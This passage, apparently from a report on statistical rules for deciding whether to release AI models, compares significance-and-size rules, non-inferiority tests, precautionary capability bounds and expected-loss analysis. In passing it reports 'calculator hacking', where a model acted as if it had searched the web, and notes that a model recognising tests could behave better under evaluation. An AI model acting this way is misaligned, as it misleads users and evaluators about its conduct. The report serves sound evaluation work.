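The rules would still disagree without pairing, because the 90% interval would run from 0.25 to 0.95 pp and end below the margin. They disagree because "pass" requires that the test detect no drop at all. The margin enters that condition only through the power calculation, which sets the size of the test, and the rule then compares the data with zero. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can both reject their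 null hypotheses on the same data. The two-condition rule has no verdict for that combination.

The table shows the largest observed worsening each rule allows with a margin of 1 pp. Both rules use the paired standard error from the running example. The table starts at 1,370 prompts, the fewest that give 90% power to detect a worsening of 1 pp.

| Prompts | Standard error | Two-condition rule: "pass" below | Non-inferiority rule: "ship" below |
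|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 0.34 pp | 0.56 pp | 0.44 pp |
| 10,000 | 0.126 pp | 0.21 pp | 0.79 pp |
| 100,000 | 0.04 pp | 0.07 pp | 0.93 pp |

As the number of prompts grows, the largest observed difference that passes rises toward the margin under the non-inferiority rule but falls toward zero under the two-condition rule. Under the two-condition rule, a candidate that is truly 0.2 pp worse, a fifth of the margin, has about an 86% chance of a "pass" with 1,370 prompts, 52% with 10,000 and almost none with 100,000, where the verdict will almost always be "inconclusive". Under the non-inferiority rule, its chance of release rises from 76% to nearly 100%. The two-condition rule therefore gives a developer who wants a "pass" a reason to stop testing as soon as the power requirement is met, since more thorough testing produces more inconclusive results.

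### The power approach in drug testing

Drug regulators had used the same condition decades earlier. To show that two formulations of a drug were equivalent, companies reported that a test at the 5% level found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) calls this the power approach and compares it with the two one-sided tests that regulators now use.

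The two one-sided tests did better in most cases. The power approach was more likely to recognise equivalent drugs only where it would also have accepted non-equivalent drugs more than 5% of the time. In the smallest test in the table, the two-condition rule likewise passes the candidate that is 0.2 pp worse more often than the non-inferiority rule does (86% against 76%), but it also passes a candidate that is 1 pp worse about 10% of the time, against 5% for the non-inferiority rule.

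Requiring adequate power is still much better than using a significance test alone. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures*, a study of laboratory tests on tablets, notes that the two one-sided tests, unlike the ordinary t-test, do not favour samples with large standard deviations. The power requirement excludes the noisiest experiments, but among the rest, the noisier test still has the more lenient pass condition, as the table shows.

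The requirement can also make "pass" impossible. For routine use, *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, with early stopping where the evidence is clear, and states that this gives adequate power to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. By its own formula, detecting a 15-point drop with 90% power takes about 106 runs of each version if the agent normally passes 90% of its runs. With 30 runs of each, the power is about 47%. If the team applied the rule as written, an unchanged agent could not pass, and nearly every change to it would go to manual review.

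### A drop of exactly the minimum size

The "fail" condition has a different weakness. It requires the observed drop to reach δ, but the observed drop varies around the true one. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will fall short about half the time, so the rule catches a drop of that size at most about half the time. A larger sample narrows the variation but does not raise this limit.

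This contradicts a theorem in the paper. The theorem gives a sample size at which the rule is supposed to return "fail" with a probability of at least 1 − β when the true drop is δ:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates of the old and new versions, and the two constants correspond to an α of 5% and a β of 10%. If the pass rates are 98% and 97%, δ is 1 pp and the formula gives about 4,170 prompts per model. With that many prompts, any observed drop above roughly 0.56 pp is significant, so whether a larger drop gets "fail" or "inconclusive" depends only on the size condition. The actual chances are about 50% for "fail", 40% for "inconclusive" and 10% for "pass", although according to the theorem the chance of "fail" should be at least 90%.

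The error is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that the drop will be significant with a probability of at least 90%, and that the observed drop will reach δ with a probability of at least one half. The last step infers that both will happen at least 90% of the time, but two events cannot happen together more often than the less likely of them happens alone. The inequality cited for positively correlated events guarantees only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The paper also states that the power approaches 1 − β when the true drop is larger than δ, and that this is typical in practice. That is closer to the truth, but at the prescribed sample size the rule returns "fail" 90% of the time only once the true drop is about 1.44 times δ.

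The two-condition rule blocks a candidate whose true difference equals the margin half the time, which is not a defect in itself. The non-inferiority rule is even less likely to block such a candidate, returning "do not ship" about 5% of the time, "ship" about 5% of the time and "inconclusive" otherwise. However, the two-condition rule does not limit the risk of blocking a candidate that is worse by slightly less than the margin. With 4,170 prompts per model, it would block a candidate that is truly 0.9 pp worse, and therefore acceptable by the team's own standard, about 38% of the time. Its significance test limits only the risk of blocking a candidate that is no worse at all. "Significant and at least 1 pp" can easily be misread as "significantly more than 1 pp", which is a much stronger finding.

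There is no experimental evidence yet on how well the rule catches regressions. The experiments in *AgentAssay* comprised 7,605 runs with five models, but in its comparison of testing methods every agent passed every task, so there were no regressions to detect. The paper leaves experiments with deliberately damaged agents to a later version. Its best-known figure, a detection power of 86%, comes from a different test, which detects changes in behaviour such as response length, tool use or number of steps. That test sets no minimum size for a change, and the changes it detected did not make any agent fail. A team that blocked releases on its results would again be blocking them over differences too small to matter.

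### What can be said for the rule, and how to repair it

The framework's designer had much larger regressions in mind. The paper opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a provider changed the underlying model without notice. With 100 runs of each version and a minimum drop of 10 points, the two-condition rule would return "fail" about 99% of the time. How the rule behaves close to the margin hardly matters when the purpose is to catch drops this large.

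The rule is also quicker to block than the non-inferiority rule. If the 10,000-prompt test had shown a worsening of 1.1 pp, the result under the two-condition rule would have been "fail". Under the non-inferiority rule it would have been inconclusive, because the 90% interval, from 0.89 to 1.31 pp, would have contained the margin. When a worsening is statistically significant but smaller than the margin, a person reviews it instead of the release failing automatically, and may notice that all the new harmful answers concern the same subject. This is reasonable for a team with few releases and time to look at each one.

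These defences are weaker for safety comparisons between successive models, where differences are often a fraction of a percentage point and tests are large. Many results then fall between zero and the margin, and the rule sends almost all of them to review.

The easiest fix is to give the two kinds of inconclusive result different names, for example "real but below the margin" and "undecided for lack of precision", and to print the interval next to the verdict. A reviewer could then see whether more runs would help. These changes do not affect the rule's error rates.

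A team that wants to catch true drops of 1 pp reliably could lower the observed drop at which the rule returns "fail". With 10,000 prompts and the paired standard error, a cut-off of 0.84 pp would catch 90% of these drops, but it would also block half of the candidates that are truly 0.84 pp worse.

A more thorough fix is to compare the bounds of the interval with the margin. The rule then becomes the non-inferiority rule, with its 5% error rates, but it blocks candidates less often. In the 10,000-prompt test, a candidate would have to be about 1.37 pp worse to have a 90% chance of a "fail", compared with 1.16 pp under the original rule. A team that releases inconclusive candidates by default would therefore lose some protection.

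*AgentAssay* includes a rule close to this repair. As an alternative to significance testing, it proposes calculating the probability, given the data, that the new version is worse by more than δ. The verdict is "fail" if this probability is above 95%, "pass" if it is below 10%, and "inconclusive" in between. With a neutral prior and the samples treated as separate, the probability of a worsening above 1 pp is about 3% for the 10,000-prompt test, which is a "pass", and about 27% for the 1,000-prompt test, which is "inconclusive". The paper's two methods therefore give different verdicts on the 10,000-prompt data, and only the alternative method compares the drop with the margin.

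### Related rules for model comparisons

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) combines significance and size differently. It tests whether further training improved Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses among written options. To pass, a result must show a gain of at least five percentage points and have a p-value below 0.01. A gain that meets only one of these conditions is inconclusive. A gain that meets neither fails, as does any result that shows no gain.

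None of the four tests under this rule ended inconclusive. Further training on support tickets raised accuracy on new tickets by 19.5 points, which is far above the minimum on any reading. The other comparisons are closer to it. Their reported gains, p-values and numbers of items together determine how many answers changed in each direction, and so give approximate 90% intervals:

| Comparison | Gain (points) | p-value | Conditions met | 90% interval (points) |
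|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-trained against released model, on staff requests | 1.5 | 0.541 | Neither | −1.5 to 4.4 |
| With against without training on staff requests | 6.6 | 0.002 | Both | 3.3 to 9.9 |
| Trained model against a simple word-based classifier, on tickets | 4.6 | 0.078 | Neither | 0.8 to 8.4 |
| Trained model against the same classifier, on staff requests | 0.7 | 0.875 | Neither | −3.1 to 4.5 |

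The gain of 6.6 points passes although the true gain could be as low as 3.3 points, because the five-point minimum applies to the observed gain. "Neither" also covers two different situations. On staff requests, the data rule out a five-point advantage over the classifier. On tickets they do not, and the test was too small to tell. (Khan and colleagues count the two classifier comparisons as a single test, which fails as a whole.)

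An imprecise comparison therefore tends to fail under this rule, whereas *AgentAssay* would call it inconclusive. Failing it is defensible when the claim is of an improvement, since whoever makes the claim should supply the evidence, and failing means only that the evidence fell short. The same rule would be dangerous as a test for harm, because a harmful candidate that met neither condition in a small test would count as "harm not shown". Khan and colleagues used a different rule to test whether the additional training had damaged accuracy on tickets. It required the whole 95% interval to lie within two points of zero. The interval ran from −2.1 to 4.1 points, so they recorded the result as inconclusive.

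In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) accepts one agent as better than another only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the estimated difference is at least 2 percentage points. Huang labels a comparison that fails either condition "underpowered". Huang applied this rule to the ten highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after weighting the results so that each of the 12 software projects counted equally. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, five had a clear winner, and one depended on the weighting.

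"Underpowered" normally means that a test was too small. Huang also uses it for a small but precisely measured difference, and states that more data would not necessarily change the conclusion. In one of the study's simulations, the procedure is supposed to return "underpowered" whenever the true difference is below 2 points. The count of 39 does not separate the two reasons, though lack of precision probably accounts for most of it, since the 95% intervals for two of the leading agents' scores are each more than 14 points wide. The ambiguity matters little for a leaderboard, because no winner should be declared in either case, but a release manager needs to know which reason applies.

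Ortin also asks for both statistical evidence and practical relevance, along with a sufficiently precise estimate and attention to how much each system varies between runs. He deliberately gives no decision rule and leaves the researcher to weigh these criteria. In his example the criteria agree, because one model solves 11 percentage points more programming problems than the other, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. They conflict when a difference is statistically significant but small, and his methodology does not specify which should take priority.

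## The case for holding back whenever harm is detected or cannot be excluded

When a worsening is certain but small, the non-inferiority rule allows the candidate to ship, and *AgentAssay*'s rule sends it to review. A precautionary developer keeps the current model, because shipping a more dangerous one may cause harm that can't be undone. Wrongly keeping the current model loses some time and some improvements, but the developer can test again next month.

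The precautionary view takes two forms. For measures such as harmful compliance, any demonstrated worsening is a reason to stop, so the margin is zero. For dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer assumes the capability is present until tests rule it out, so an inconclusive result triggers safeguards.

### A margin of zero

Supporters of a zero margin distrust whoever sets the margin. A positive margin has to be justified, and the developer who justifies it usually wants to release the model. A zero margin requires only the promise that a new model will be no less safe than the old one. A positive margin also lets safety decline gradually. If each of five successive models is 0.6 pp worse than its predecessor, each may pass a test with a 1 pp margin, yet the harmful-compliance rate will have risen from 2% to 5%.

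The test that Kübler and colleagues propose for detecting degraded models suits this view, although they designed it for accuracy. It is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which gives the probability of at least as many changes for the worse if each change were equally likely to go either way. In the 10,000-prompt test, 110 of the 160 changed prompts turned harmful, and the probability is about one in a million. In the 1,000-prompt test, 11 of 16 turned harmful, and the probability is 0.105. These p-values are half the two-sided ones because the test checks only for worsening.

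A developer with many safety measures also has to decide what counts as a worsening, because testing each one separately produces more false alarms. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine measures into one test. The pooled test adds up the changed items across all measures, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. The max-drop test takes the measure with the largest drop relative to its standard error and uses simulated coin tosses to find how large the largest drop would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values.

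The choice between the pooled and max-drop tests can change the verdict. Llama-3.1 8B with its weights stored in 8 bits lost only 0.11 percentage points of accuracy overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 because the loss was concentrated. A developer who promises no worsening on any measure needs something like the max-drop test.

A zero margin makes the most sense for changes that should not affect a model's behaviour, such as new hardware or serving software. Kübler and colleagues tested four such changes, including simply running the same model again. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the tests flagged none of the four changes. A significant drop after such a change usually points to a fault. One compressed version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original, and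 a spot check with different software suggested a bug in the program that ran it.

For a new model, which is supposed to behave differently, the main objection to a zero margin is the familiar one that a large enough test blocks almost any slightly worse candidate. The chance of detecting a true worsening δ with n prompts is approximately

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(n / p))

where p is the share of prompts whose outcome changes and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1.6% of prompts changing, as in the running example, a zero-margin rule blocks candidates this often:

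| Prompts | Candidate truly 0.1 pp worse | Candidate truly 0.6 pp worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 20% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With only 1,000 prompts, the candidate that is 0.6 pp worse is released more than half the time, so the rule gives developers a reason to run small tests. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the number of prompts, but that would in effect set a margin again. With 10,000 prompts, the rule blocks any candidate whose observed worsening exceeds about 0.21 pp, and someone would have to justify that figure.

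Kübler and colleagues write that a model can still be useful despite some loss of accuracy, depending on how much faster or cheaper it is to run, so they do not treat a significant loss as decisive.

### One false release among 146

Zero tolerance is easier to defend for individual failures that should never happen. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested a system that reads a machine's written requirements and determines which sensor channel to use and whether its sign is normal or reversed. A reversed sign can make a control loop unstable. A small language model proposes answers for requirements a simple parser cannot handle. Fixed rules, without a language model, then decide whether to release each answer. A false release is a released answer that disagrees with the answer key.

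İşcan set the criteria for each verdict before constructing the test. The claim that at most 5% of released answers are false is "supported" if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-answer rate is at most 5%, "refuted" if the lower bound is above 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the main test, the system released 83 answers, none of them false, which gave an upper bound of 3.54%.

İşcan then ran the unchanged system on 252 new tasks. It released 146 answers, one of which was false. The upper bound still fell to 3.21%, because the additional releases outweighed the failure, so the verdict by the bound alone was again "supported". But two stricter rules also applied. One changes the verdict to "inconclusive" if all the false releases concern the same machine, which is always true when there is only one. The other, a pre-registered stopping rule, led İşcan to pause the campaign.

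The pause was reasonable because the failure had an identifiable cause. One clause of the requirement referred to a quantity as "that same head". The rules did not cover this phrase and extracted no information about the sign from the clause, which left them with only one value, so they failed to flag a problem. The same error occurred in all five runs of the task. The fault appeared once in 146 releases, but any requirement worded this way could trigger it again.

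The "inconclusive" label is harder to defend. With two false releases on two different machines, the first of the stricter rules would not have applied, the upper bound would have been about 4.2%, and the verdict would have been "supported". One failure therefore led to a worse label than two would have. A rule that stops after any failure does not have this flaw.

### Present until ruled out

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a system can do, and concludes that protective measures have to go beyond that bound by an unknown amount.

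Evaluators also have to rely on substitutes for what they want to measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators can't test whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, so they can instead check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

For these reasons, *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced systems, accepts "the model is not capable enough to be dangerous" as a cautious argument only when the model falls short by a large margin. The margin is needed because someone could later connect the model to tools that make it more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly holds that confidence in this argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold for concern.

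Models have been approaching such thresholds quickly. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* pointed out that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the Lab-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. A score near the experts' removes the easiest evidence that a model is safe, even though it does not show that the model is dangerous, so a precautionary developer assumes that the capability is present.

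### How many clean trials rule out a rate

Ruling out a capability entirely is impossible, but a developer can rule out that it appears more often than some rate. Suppose a model produces a dangerous result in a share r of independent trials. The probability that n trials are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. If this probability is at most 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is below r. The number of trials required is therefore

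n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

For a rate of 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. For small rates, n is close to 3 / r, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
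| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are the smallest tests that can succeed, and acceptable models often fail them. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, a run of 299 trials will be clean only about 22% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, that rises to 74%. A developer who uses the smallest test therefore has a good chance of passing only if the model's true rate is well below the limit.

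*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the problem as a one-sided test of whether a capability's true rate is below a safety threshold. It also describes a sequential version, in which the evaluator compares the two hypotheses after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing several capabilities at once requires more trials. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate equally among them, so with ten capabilities, a 1% threshold takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

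Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Under the precautionary rule, those capabilities would still count as present.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten attempts at each of 30 similar tasks provide less evidence than 300 independent trials. A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it could pass any number of trials and still cause harm in real use.

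### A bound from 700,000 samples

Large samples of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed for using such samples. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the candidate model write the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often the known kinds occur.

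Such simulated conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the material from each type of traditional evaluation as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to the share for real ones.

The study bounds the rate of unknown kinds of misbehaviour using about 700,000 samples of real traffic from after the release of GPT-5.4, so the bound could not have informed the decision to release that model. Before examining this traffic, the researchers registered the hypothesis that it contained no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above 0.00286% (about one in 35,000), the lowest rate their audit could reliably detect.

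A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of samples would appear about 20 times in 700,000 samples on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5%. Williams and colleagues assumed at most ten new kinds of behaviour, so the probability that any kind this common would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. They also assumed that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times or more. The audit found no new kind, so under these assumptions it rules out, at 95% confidence, any that occurs in 0.00286% of samples or more.

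If the audit could recognise a single occurrence of one particular behaviour, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%. The published bound is nearly seven times higher because it allows for an imperfect audit and for several kinds of behaviour. Even so, there is only weak evidence that the audit finds everything that occurs ten times. The researchers showed in retrospect that it would have caught one relatively common behaviour before release: "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The bound also doesn't cover business accounts, coding tools or conversations with attached files, because the sample left them out.

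Developers could compute an upper bound from simulated replies before release, but that bound could also be too low. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. An upper bound based on the simulated replies would almost certainly have been below the real rate. More samples would not have helped, since the error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

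Neither kind of sample provides much information about very rare disasters, either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct test of a dangerous capability is to compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The difference is the model's uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells. Half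 the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all the tasks together. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial. (The two upper limits agree by coincidence.)

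The trial found no significant difference in its main result, but this is weak evidence of safety because, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

A precautionary developer needs to know which multiples the interval excludes. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published interval, assuming that the logarithm of the multiple is normally distributed.

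| Largest acceptable uplift | Does the 95% interval exclude more? | Approximate probability that the true uplift is larger |
|---|---|---|
| None (1 times) | No | 85% |
| 1.5 times | No | 41% |
| 2 times | No | 13% |
| 3 times | Yes | 1% |
| 5 times | Yes | close to zero |

A developer who could accept a tripling of novices' success would regard the danger as ruled out for these models. A developer who could accept at most a doubling would have to apply safeguards, even though a doubling is fairly unlikely. The interval from the main outcome gives the same verdicts.

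The exclusions apply to models from mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A more skilled user, or a novice with a newer model, might gain more.

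Ruling out a doubling of the success rate would have taken a much larger trial. If 6.6% of participants succeeded with or without AI, the trial would have needed about 365 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling at the 5% error rate used for release decisions. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, it would have needed about 1,170 per group.

### Decisions made on "cannot rule out"

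Developers already take this kind of precaution. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability to ChatGPT agent. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In early September, it confirmed the "Critical" classification and started a limited release.

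Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than earlier models because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold for dangerous weapons, though it had not established this.

In each of these cases, the developer eventually released the model. Its doubts led it to choose the safeguards it did and, for Astra, to delay some of the work. A precautionary rule applied this way is much easier to follow than one that forbids release until someone proves that the model lacks the capability.

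Outsiders can rarely check the opposite decision, that a model is below the threshold and needs no additional safeguards. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, note that when developers report no uplift above a threshold, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. The paper proposes a rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that researchers should not use such a claim in a paper to justify a release unless they can show the supporting material at least to confidential reviewers.

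### What precaution costs

The two forms of precaution lead to opposite verdicts on the running example. The last two rows of the table combine them, so the developer ships only if the test detects no worsening and rules out a worsening as large as the stated limit.

| Rule | 10,000 prompts (0.39 to 0.81 pp) | 1,000 prompts (−0.06 to 1.26 pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any worsening is detected | Keep current model | Ship |
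| Stop unless a worsening of 1 pp is ruled out | Ship | Keep current model |
| Both, with a limit of 1 pp | Keep current model | Keep current model |
| Both, with a limit of zero | Keep current model | Keep current model |

The last rule is the strictest, because ruling out any worsening means proving that the candidate is safer. An equally safe candidate would pass only 5% of the time, however many prompts the developer used. A developer who applied this rule to dozens of measures would hardly ever release anything, though some people may want every new model to be demonstrably safer than the last.

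Combining the forms with a limit of 1 pp is more workable. An equally safe candidate would ship about 80% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 95% of the time with 10,000. Very small tests no longer help the developer, but very large ones still put the developer at a disadvantage, as they do under *AgentAssay*'s rule. The combined rule allows the largest observed worsening, 0.5 pp, at about 1,730 prompts, so a developer with a slightly worse candidate would do best to stop testing at that number.

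Holding back also has drawbacks that no safety test of the candidate will show. Users keep the current model, including any faults the candidate may have fixed. Safeguards against biological misuse can obstruct legitimate researchers. If the current model already provides the same dangerous help, withholding the candidate does not remove that help.

Holding back is easiest to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic and the developer can still obtain better evidence, and harder to justify when that evidence is impractical to collect. If ruling out a doubling of novices' success takes a trial with more than 700 people, and new models appear every few months, developers will have to treat the capability as present whatever the true uplift is.

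## The case for weighing expected losses instead of testing

The rules described so far all rely on a conventional error rate, usually 5%, which doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Keeping the current model can also be the wrong choice. Decision theorists therefore want the developer to estimate the expected loss from each option and choose the one with the smaller loss.

### What a 5% error rate leaves out

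The economist Charles Manski has criticised medical trials on these grounds for two decades. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), he imagines a cancer that patients survive for a year on average with the usual treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. With a conventional trial, there is a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. A patient loses eight months of life from the first mistake and four years from the second. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives expected losses of 12 days and almost ten months. Swapping the two error rates would change the expected losses to about seven weeks and ten weeks.

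Significance tests also favour whatever is already in use. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, cites an early trial of a drug combination, lopinavir–ritonavir, for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received it, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not significant, and the trial's report concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski argues that doctors had little reason to defer to standard care for a new disease, when no treatment was known to work well. (The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. The choice with the better odds can still turn out wrong.)

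### The break-even point

Suppose each percentage point of worsening does harm worth k, and the candidate's other advantages are worth B in the same units. If the true worsening is Δ, shipping the candidate instead of keeping the current model produces a net loss of kΔ − B. The developer doesn't know Δ, but the expected net loss is k times the expected worsening, minus B. Shipping is the better choice if

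E[Δ] < B / k

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the worsening at which the added harm cancels the benefits. It gives the margin a concrete meaning. If a developer expects a million harmful requests and would accept up to 10,000 more harmful answers to get the candidate's benefits, the break-even point is 1 percentage point.

The width of the confidence interval does not appear in this inequality. When losses rise linearly, the chance that the worsening is 0.3 pp larger than expected is offset by an equal chance that it is 0.3 pp smaller. Claxton (1999) based a rule for health care on this in *The irrelevance of inference*. Under this rule, as summarised by Dakin and Wordsworth in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit whether or not the difference is statistically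 significant, and uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

In their example, a Scottish infertility trial, insemination led to six more births per 100 women than no treatment (p = 0.09). An analyst who treated this non-significant effect as zero would have recommended no treatment because it is cheaper. But each additional birth cost about £5,600 and was valued at £10,000 or more in surveys, so insemination was the better choice by Claxton's rule.

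To apply the rule to the running example, a developer needs a prior, a probability distribution for what it believed about the worsening before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, the distribution after the test is approximately normal, centred on the observed 0.6 pp, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The expected worsening is then 0.6 pp with either 1,000 or 10,000 prompts. If the break-even point is 1 pp, the developer should ship in both cases, for an expected net gain equivalent to avoiding 0.4 pp of harmful compliance. The 1,000-prompt result was inconclusive under the interval rule, but this rule has no inconclusive verdict, and whether to collect more data is a separate question.

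### What more data would be worth

More data are valuable only if they might change the decision. If the developer could learn the true worsening before deciding, it would avoid a loss of Δ − m whenever Δ turned out to be above the break-even point m. Averaged over the possible values of Δ, this saving is the expected value of perfect information:

SE × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |m − d| / SE

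Here d is the observed worsening, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−z) is the area below −z. With 1,000 prompts, SE is 0.40 pp and z is 1, so the value is 0.40 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about 0.033 pp, equivalent to avoiding about 330 harmful answers per million harmful requests. With 10,000 prompts, z is 3.16 and the value is about 0.00003 pp, over a thousand times smaller.

| Break-even point | Better choice with either test | Value of perfect information, 10,000 prompts (harmful answers per million requests) | The same, 1,000 prompts |
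|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pp | Ship | 0.3 | 330 |
| 0.5 pp | Keep current model | 155 | 1,145 |
| 0.3 pp | Keep current model | 4 | 525 |

No real test gives perfect information, so these values are upper limits on what one is worth. By a similar calculation, with a break-even point of 1 pp, adding 1,000 prompts to the 1,000-prompt test is worth about 100 harmful answers per million harmful requests, and adding 9,000 is worth about 285. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how many harmful requests the model will receive. The 9,000 extra prompts are worth about 2,850 harmful answers if it receives ten million such requests, but only about three if it receives 10,000.

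If the developer keeps the current model during the additional testing, it also forgoes the candidate's expected net gain for that period. Waiting for the 9,000 prompts is therefore worthwhile only if the delay is less than about 7% of the candidate's time in service, or 12 days in six months. Running existing prompts takes far less time than that, though writing and checking new ones might not.

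Dakin and Wordsworth also give an example where uncertainty may count against adoption. In a trial of steroid sprays for glue ear in children, the sprays cost £347 per additional child cured, which looks like good value. But the probability that they improved the cure rate at all was at most 65%, and the children who received them did slightly worse on a broader measure of health. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that it may be better to use such a treatment only in research, provided further research is worth its cost, because adopting a treatment and later reversing the decision is expensive. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model quickly, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

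### Choosing without a prior

Manski accepts Claxton's kind of calculation when there is a credible prior but thinks there often isn't one. He instead evaluates a decision rule by its regret, which is the probability that the rule makes the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice. Regret depends on the unknown truth, so he looks for rules whose largest possible regret is small.

Choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial does well by this standard. Manski reports that, with 145 patients per treatment, this rule has a maximum regret of 1 percentage point of treatment success, compared with 5 points for a conventional significance test. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reports that the rule was always much closer to optimal than common tests over a wide range of sample sizes and designs.

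The equivalent rule for a release is to ship if the observed worsening is below the break-even point, which gives the same verdicts as the flat prior. Its maximum regret is 0.17 standard errors, or about 0.07 pp with 1,000 prompts. If the developer follows the interval rule and keeps the current model after an inconclusive result, the maximum regret is 0.84 standard errors, or about 0.33 pp. That maximum occurs when the candidate is about 0.4 pp worse, which is still worth shipping, but the test usually can't show that it is.

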